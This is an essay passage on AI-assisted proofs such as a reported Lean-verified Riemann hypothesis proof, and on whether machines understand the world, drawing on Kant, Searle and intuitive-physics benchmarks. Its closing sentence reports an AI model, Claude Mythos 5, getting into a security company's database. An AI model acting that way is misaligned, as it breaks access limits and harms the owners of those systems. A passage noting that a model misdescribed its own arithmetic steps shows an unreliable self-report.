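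The best-known result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis as a claim about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis implies that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number this would predict by at most a little more than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the prediction is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of 129, while √n is 1,000. Nobody had previously proved that the difference stays this small for every n.

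On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had made with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Whose insight was it?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's letter about how he and Claude found the proof. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. The method descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settled a version of the hypothesis for other mathematical objects. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a solution of an equation is repeated. For example, (x − 3)² = 0 has the solution 3 with multiplicity two. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart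 to multiplicity.

The two of them looked for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a sum of length X, the chain should have length √X. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but he added, "And yet, what else could it be?" People often describe insight as an idea that is surprising when it comes and seems inevitable afterwards. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such moments.

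Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims made for AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that a mathematician with "brilliant instincts" drove the process over several months, and that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge chose the direction, so Marcus is right that this was a collaboration, but Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Other results needed much less guidance. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

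The proof also doesn't fit the division of labour that many mathematicians had expected, because choosing √X was creative by any ordinary standard. Willison (2026) quotes a June article in which the mathematician Terence Tao envisaged people doing the creative parts of large projects while AI did most of the technical work.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that machines lack insight and that mathematics needs it. Either finding such proofs requires direct insight, in which case Claude has some, or someone without insight could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. A follower of Yamagishi can choose the second option and say that insight means seeing a truth, not finding a proof. That is consistent, but then a lack of insight no longer explains why a machine would fail at any piece of mathematics.

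### What the checks rest on

The Lean and Mathlib communities checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that the proof is valid. Computers did most of this, but for the formal statement the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had compared it with what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

This comparison matters because a checker certifies only the statement it is given. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's finding that, of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960. Its code is valid, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. An AI could probably make such comparisons too, but no proof inside Lean can establish that a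 formal sentence captures an informal idea.

Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities add that these proofs hold "relative to set theory". By Gödel's theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So the chain of proofs stops where Aristotle said it must, at principles that nobody has proved. Mathematicians accept the axioms of set theory partly because they seem evident and partly because a century of use has produced no contradiction, and a machine could rely on that record even if the axioms did not seem evident to it.

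The computer-checked proofs of 2026 therefore don't test Lucas and Penrose's claim about seeing truths beyond any fixed system, because the proofs all follow from axioms that people had already accepted. A machine would come closer to seeing such truths if it proposed an axiom that doesn't follow from the existing ones and that mathematicians came to find just as evident. Penrose could still object that it was the mathematicians who saw that the axiom was true.

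### Knowing that a theorem is true without seeing why

Yamagishi described a machine that calculates without seeing, and the Riemann proof has put mathematicians in a similar position: they know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet fully understand why. Alpöge published no readable version of the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version is about 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke.

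In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure could check without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and use to make further progress. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a formally certified answer is not yet a solution, and they apply this to OpenAI's answer to a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published a written argument along with the Lean code, but Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found the argument does not correspond to the code.

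Some proofs are easier to understand than others. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks three results from November by how "digested" they are. The most digested is a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids more simply than the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down after a finite time. Next is a similar result for Navier–Stokes, whose strategy is broadly clear but whose paper needs more work. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof comes last. People used AI heavily to produce all three, so using AI does not by itself make a proof unreadable.

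Mathematicians want readable proofs for practical reasons as well. In September, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the Riemann proof and reconstruct its ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

It is less clear whether the machines have the insight their readers lack. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) quoted the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck in June as saying that models were weak at understanding why they were doing something, because they had no broader agenda. A person may solve a problem as part of an agenda lasting decades. But having an agenda is different from seeing why a theorem is true, and a model could be good at either without the other.

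Researchers could test part of this by asking a model to shorten the Riemann proof, which Alpöge expects someone to simplify massively. The model would have to separate the few ideas that make the proof work from the millions of lines that carry them out, then explain those ideas to people who could use them on other problems. When a colleague does this, mathematicians usually take it as evidence that he or she has seen why the theorem is true.

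## Whether understanding the world needs intuition

Mathematicians know from the computer-checked proof of November 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand why. In ordinary subjects, too, people can know that something is true without understanding it, and philosophers disagree about what understanding requires beyond knowledge. The no-understanding argument depends on the assumption that it requires intuition.

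### Knowing facts and grasping connections

A pupil can memorise that the Moon causes the tides, that most coasts have two high tides a day, and that the tides are highest around new and full Moon. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), the American philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argued that knowing separate facts like these is not understanding. The pupil understands the tides when she grasps how the facts connect, for instance that the tides are highest around new and full Moon because the Sun and Moon then pull along the same line.

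Stephen Grimm, another American philosopher, explains grasping partly as an ability to work out how a change in one thing would affect another. Someone who understands the tides can say what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away, even if her textbook doesn't cover it. Catherine Elgin adds in *True Enough* (2017) that falsehoods sometimes help us understand things. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases by treating molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the model helps us see why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside.

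Technology largely aims to optimise performance on a task, while science often pursues understanding, according to Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026). The difference matters most when the task changes. A table of tide times predicts high water in one harbour very well, but it would be useless on a planet with two moons.

Kvanvig, Grimm and Elgin were writing about people, and grasping something may involve more than having an ability. On a thin account, understanding requires only the ability, so anything that can explain, predict and handle new cases well enough understands. Thick accounts require more. One adds acquaintance through the senses, so someone who has only read about the sea doesn't fully understand it. Others add conscious experience, or caring about how things turn out.

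### Concepts without sensory intuition

The best-known argument that understanding the world requires the senses comes from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he wrote that "thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind". By intuition he meant our acquaintance with particular things, which humans get only through the senses. He argued that without it, a concept has no object that we could know anything about. For example, without any experience of one event following another in time, the concept of a cause is only the idea of something from which something else follows.

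Kant denied that humans have an intuition that works by thought alone, though he thought God might have one if it existed. Anyone who uses Kant to argue that machines lack understanding is therefore appealing to intuition through the senses, which is hard to combine with the Vatican's appeal to direct insight.

Engelsberg Ideas' *What Kant and Spinoza can teach us about AI* suggests that machines have a counterpart to Kantian intuition. Kant held that space and time are forms the mind brings to experience, and the essay compares them to structure that engineers build into a program. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has the constraints of three-dimensional space built in. Built-in structure meets only half of Kant's requirement for intuition, because objects must also supply sensory material. The essay also compares raw data to Kant's "thing in itself", but Kant thought we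 could never receive things in themselves as data.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave Kant's point a modern form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition would lead her to more characters that she couldn't interpret. Harnad proposed grounding some symbols in the ability to recognise things through the senses, and building the rest from those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a striped horse, can pick out a zebra the first time she sees one.

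A network that has learned only from text is like the dictionary reader, though it has far more information, because its text includes people using words as well as defining them. The leading models now also take in pictures, and some take in sound. They can name things in photographs, which is much of what Harnad asked for. Grounding therefore seems to come in degrees, and tests can measure how much of it a machine has.

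### The Chinese Room

John Searle's thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is meant to show that no such test could settle the matter. It goes like this:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. It tells him which Chinese characters to write in reply to which others, going only by their shapes.
2. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes characters back.
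3. The rules are so good that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
4. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what a single character meant.

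This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. A defender of the systems reply can deny that. None of the man's brain cells understands English, but together they make up someone who does. Memorising the rules might similarly produce a second system that understands Chinese, which the man can't access. Searle found this absurd, but he gave little argument against it beyond our sense that nobody else is there.

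That sense may come from picturing the wrong thing. A neural network with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce each piece of a word. A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years for each piece. We have no experience of anything like this, so our first impression is unreliable.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the man in the room would merely receive more symbols. He would not know that some came from a camera, or that some of those he sent back moved the robot's legs. Searle also pointed out that anyone who gives the robot reply has conceded that shuffling symbols is not enough. Harnad would accept that point, since he wanted symbols to depend on a working ability to recognise things.

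Searle thought that some machines can understand, because he counted the brain as a machine. He thought its understanding came from biological powers that a program doesn't have. But by his own description, the Chinese room answers any question as well as a Chinese speaker does. It therefore understands Chinese on the thin account, so his argument can only support a thick one.

### Surprise at impossible events

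On the thin account, researchers can find out how much a machine understands by testing it on new cases. Psychologists do this with babies, who can't answer questions, by using violation-of-expectation tests. A baby watches two events that differ in one respect. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or vanishes. If babies look longer at the impossible event, psychologists infer that the babies expected objects to still exist when out of sight.

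Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA, a network built at Meta. V-JEPA learned by predicting hidden parts of videos, without being given any rules about objects. One part of the network turns the video into a more abstract summary, and another predicts the summary of the hidden part rather than every pixel.

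To test V-JEPA, the researchers had it predict the next moments of a clip and measured how far its prediction was from what followed. They called this distance surprise. For each pair of clips,

score = surprise at the impossible clip − surprise at the possible clip.

A positive score counts as a correct answer, and guessing would be right half the time. V-JEPA answered 98% correctly on a test called IntPhys, and 66% and 62% on two others. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can learn to understand intuitive physics from prediction, without the inborn knowledge of objects that some psychologists attribute to babies.

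*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in IntPhys that makes the 98% doubtful. The makers of IntPhys created many impossible clips by joining the start of one computer-generated video to the end of another. The visual noise changes at the join, too slightly for a person to notice. A simple program that checked only for this change picked out the impossible clip in nearly all of 6,480 pairs, although it had no representation of objects.

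Villar-Corrales and colleagues repaired the clips and tested several networks again. Their own network's score fell from 99.4% to 70.8%, the best result on the repaired clips, and the score of a later version of V-JEPA fell from 87.3% to 69.4%. These networks had learned something about how objects behave, but much less than the original scores suggested.

### Harder tests

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with realistic scenes and moving cameras. In one set of clips, a silver ball rolls down a path. It should bounce off a brick if one is in the way, and otherwise roll straight on. The same motion is possible in one scene and impossible in another, so a network can't succeed by favouring one kind of motion. The best model at the time scored 57.5%.

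In 2026, the video networks that Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested still did no better than guessing on IntPhys 2. General-purpose models that take in both pictures and text did much better. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 74.6% on a dashboard whose makers run every model on the same tests themselves, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The general-purpose models judged each clip alone, which is harder than comparing two.

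Two newer tests go beyond watching objects. Villar-Corrales and colleagues built IntPhys-X, which requires matching sights to sounds, such as deciding whether a soundtrack belongs to a clip of two drum strikes or three. In its hardest task, a ball is under one of three cups, and the machine has to follow the swaps by sound alone. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects 522 questions about pictures and videos that most adults can answer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped chasing a bus.

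| Test | Guessing | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | 50% | 77.4% | 96.4% |
| IntPhys-X, matching sights and sounds | 50% | 65.5% | 94.8% |
| IntPhys-X, three cups | 50% | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 6.6% (best model without the pictures) | 53.6% | 93.1% |

Guo and colleagues sorted more than 8,500 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of cases the model had misjudged something visible, such as a size or the direction someone was facing. In 41% it had failed to infer something out of sight, such as what had just happened or what was behind an obstacle. It had failed to draw the right conclusion from correct facts in only 5%.

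This gives some support to the argument that machines don't understand the world. The machines of 2026 are better at reasoning than at the quick everyday judgements people make without thinking. But the gap is one of degree and has been closing. The best score on IntPhys 2 rose by about 20 points in little more than a year.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A good score can also overstate a machine's ability. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell describes AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" and recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioners, who relaxed unintentionally when he reached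 the right number. Hans couldn't answer correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer.

The program that solved IntPhys by using the test's visual noise took a shortcut like the horse's, but other shortcuts are harder to spot. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when the impossible event happens in each clip, then checked whether a network's surprise was greatest there. They used a version of V-JEPA trained on video from head cameras worn by babies and small children. In one pair, the network gave the right answer overall, but its surprise at the spot where the impossible event happened was higher for the possible clip. Early in training, the overall and local answers disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. By the end they agreed on about 89%, but that includes pairs that both got wrong.

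One safeguard is to use pairs of nearly identical questions with opposite answers, and to give credit only if a machine gets both right. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) recommends such pairs because they make surface cues much less useful. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, built 300 pairs for networks that generate video. In one pair, a box rests on a table with its centre of gravity just inside the edge in the first picture and just past it in the second. The network has to continue both pictures as videos, and the box should fall only in the second.

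Random guessing would get both pictures right 25% of the time, but the best of 11 video generators managed 18.3%. The generators did worse than chance because they tended to give both pictures the same ending, which never earns credit. When Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome in the instructions, the best score rose to 73.7%, so the generators could often draw a box falling but couldn't predict from the picture whether it would fall.

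The picture contained the information needed to find the tipping point. A model that answers in words changed its prediction on 61% of the small shifts that took an object past its tipping point, but on only 15% of equally large shifts that didn't. An AI agent that wrote code to measure the picture located the tipping point almost exactly. By measuring and calculating, the agent did better here than models that were trained on enormous amounts of video and relied on what usually comes next.

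### Structure inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a network for evidence of understanding, as they did for preferences. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, distinguishes three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, different ways of referring to a thing activate the same internal pattern, as when a network has one pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge's English name, its Japanese name and a description of it. At the second, the network keeps track of facts and how they change. At the third, it connects facts through a general principle, so it no longer needs to store each one.

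A network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello seems to have reached the second level. Its training data contained only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", from which it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could read from its internal activity which squares were occupied and by which player. When they changed this activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

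Neel Nanda and colleagues found an example of the third level in a small network that learned to add as we do on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Theirs was a clock with 113 hours. At first the network memorised the sums in its training. Later it came to represent each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and combined the angles using rules such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

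From then on it correctly answered sums it had never seen. Kvanvig's pupil changed in much the same way when she stopped reciting facts about the tides and saw what connected them.

Large language models use messier methods. When researchers at Anthropic traced how one of them added 36 and 59, they found that one set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to. Beckmann and Queloz accept that language models have kinds of understanding, but they think such overlapping methods make these very different from ours. Tracing a model's steps partly answers Mitchell's worry about shortcuts, since telling a principle from a shortcut requires finding out what the network is doing. The mismatch between the model's description and its actual steps also confirms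 that a machine's own explanation can't replace this kind of examination.

The evidence for physics is weaker. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that a simple measurement of a video network's inner layers can distinguish possible events from impossible ones up to 70.1% of the time. But the clips came from the original IntPhys, so the measurement may partly be detecting the joins in them. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) applied a similar measurement to several networks on IntPhys 2, and all scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

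A machine sometimes writes down its model of the world. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand to record what it had worked out, with notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human player. It scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, but at most 62.7% when it could keep only its notes.

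A shortcut learned from old data probably doesn't explain this, because the games were new and GPT-6 Astra had little time to learn them. It understood the games by Grimm's standard, since it could tell what each action would change. But the games are much tidier than the world, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and their rules never change by chance.

### Which kind of intuition?

The argument that machines do not understand the world is valid only if "intuition" means the same thing in the claim that understanding needs intuition and in the claim that machines lack it.

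If intuition means trained recognition, the first claim is plausible. Knowing that an overhanging box falls is of little use to someone who can't see which boxes overhang. Explicit reasoning can do some of this work, as it did for the agent that measured the picture, but the agent still needed some way to find the box. The second claim is false in this sense, because machines do have trained recognition, although it is excellent only in some settings, such as chess, and poor in others, such as a street.

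Sensory acquaintance is harder to assess. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight as a baby and later lectured on optics as a professor at Cambridge in the eighteenth century. He could explain how a rainbow forms to students who could see one. On the thin account he understood light better than they did, though on a thick account he still missed something about it. Kant wouldn't count Saunderson as a counterexample, because Saunderson still perceived objects through his other senses. A machine with a camera also receives something from objects, and Kant's argument doesn't obviously exclude it unless the machine must also have conscious experience, which the tests don't address.

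The networks that do worst on IntPhys 2 learned mainly from video, while the best ones also learned from a vast amount of text. So a lot of sensory data is not enough for understanding, even if some is necessary.

That leaves direct insight. If insight is the same thing as understanding, as Yamagishi seems to think, then understanding needs it by definition, and saying that a machine has no insight assumes that the machine doesn't understand. If insight is a separate faculty, someone has to explain what people could not understand without it. The experience of seeing how something works is a poor guide to whether one understands it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out an explanation. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, because they had understood less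 than they thought.

None of the three meanings makes both claims true without a thick account of understanding. With such an account, the argument can succeed, but it doesn't show anything about what machines will be able to do.

### If understanding needs caring

One demanding account of understanding, if correct, would undermine the other argument, that an AI would have no drive to act. In a 1979 article, the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He thought that following even a simple story takes a sense of what matters to the people in it, and that nobody can have this sense without a life of their own to care about. Suppose a woman's neighbour returns her ladder without a word the morning after they quarrelled. She understands why this stings because she has friendships she would mind losing.

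If Haugeland is right, machines should do especially badly on questions about people. GPT-6 Astra got its lowest score in Humanity's Sixth Sense on these questions, 46.1% against 89.1% for humans. But that 43-point gap is hardly bigger than its 41-point gap on questions about space and physical objects, where caring should matter less. The results therefore give Haugeland little support, though they can't refute him, since he could say that the model got the right answers without understanding.

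Di Paolo's view that only a self-maintaining body can care about anything leads to a similar conclusion about machines. *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?* gives a different argument for linking intelligence to motivation. Guan argues that performing well is not enough, because a student can solve a problem by blindly following a taught procedure. On Guan's account, intelligence comes from a network of motivations together with the ability to adapt. The student is a good example of success without understanding, but seems to lack a grasp of why the procedure works, which even a highly motivated student could lack.

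If understanding does require caring, then anything that understands the world has motives, because to care about something is to have a motive. Someone who believes that machines neither understand nor want anything can accept this, since the two beliefs then support each other. But any sign that machines are beginning to understand the world would also be a sign that they are beginning to want things. This view therefore rules out a superintelligence that understands the world without wanting anything.

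The motives that lead someone to understand other people need not be hostile or kind. A confidence trickster may understand lonely people very well because he cares about money.

On the thin account, a machine could understand a great deal and care about nothing, which is roughly what Bengio hopes to build. The reassurance then still holds for a machine without goals, but the claim that machines can't understand must be dropped. A machine that understands only in the thin sense can still do damage once someone gives it a task. Claude Mythos 5 knew enough about computer networks to get into a security company's database, whether or not it cared about anything there.
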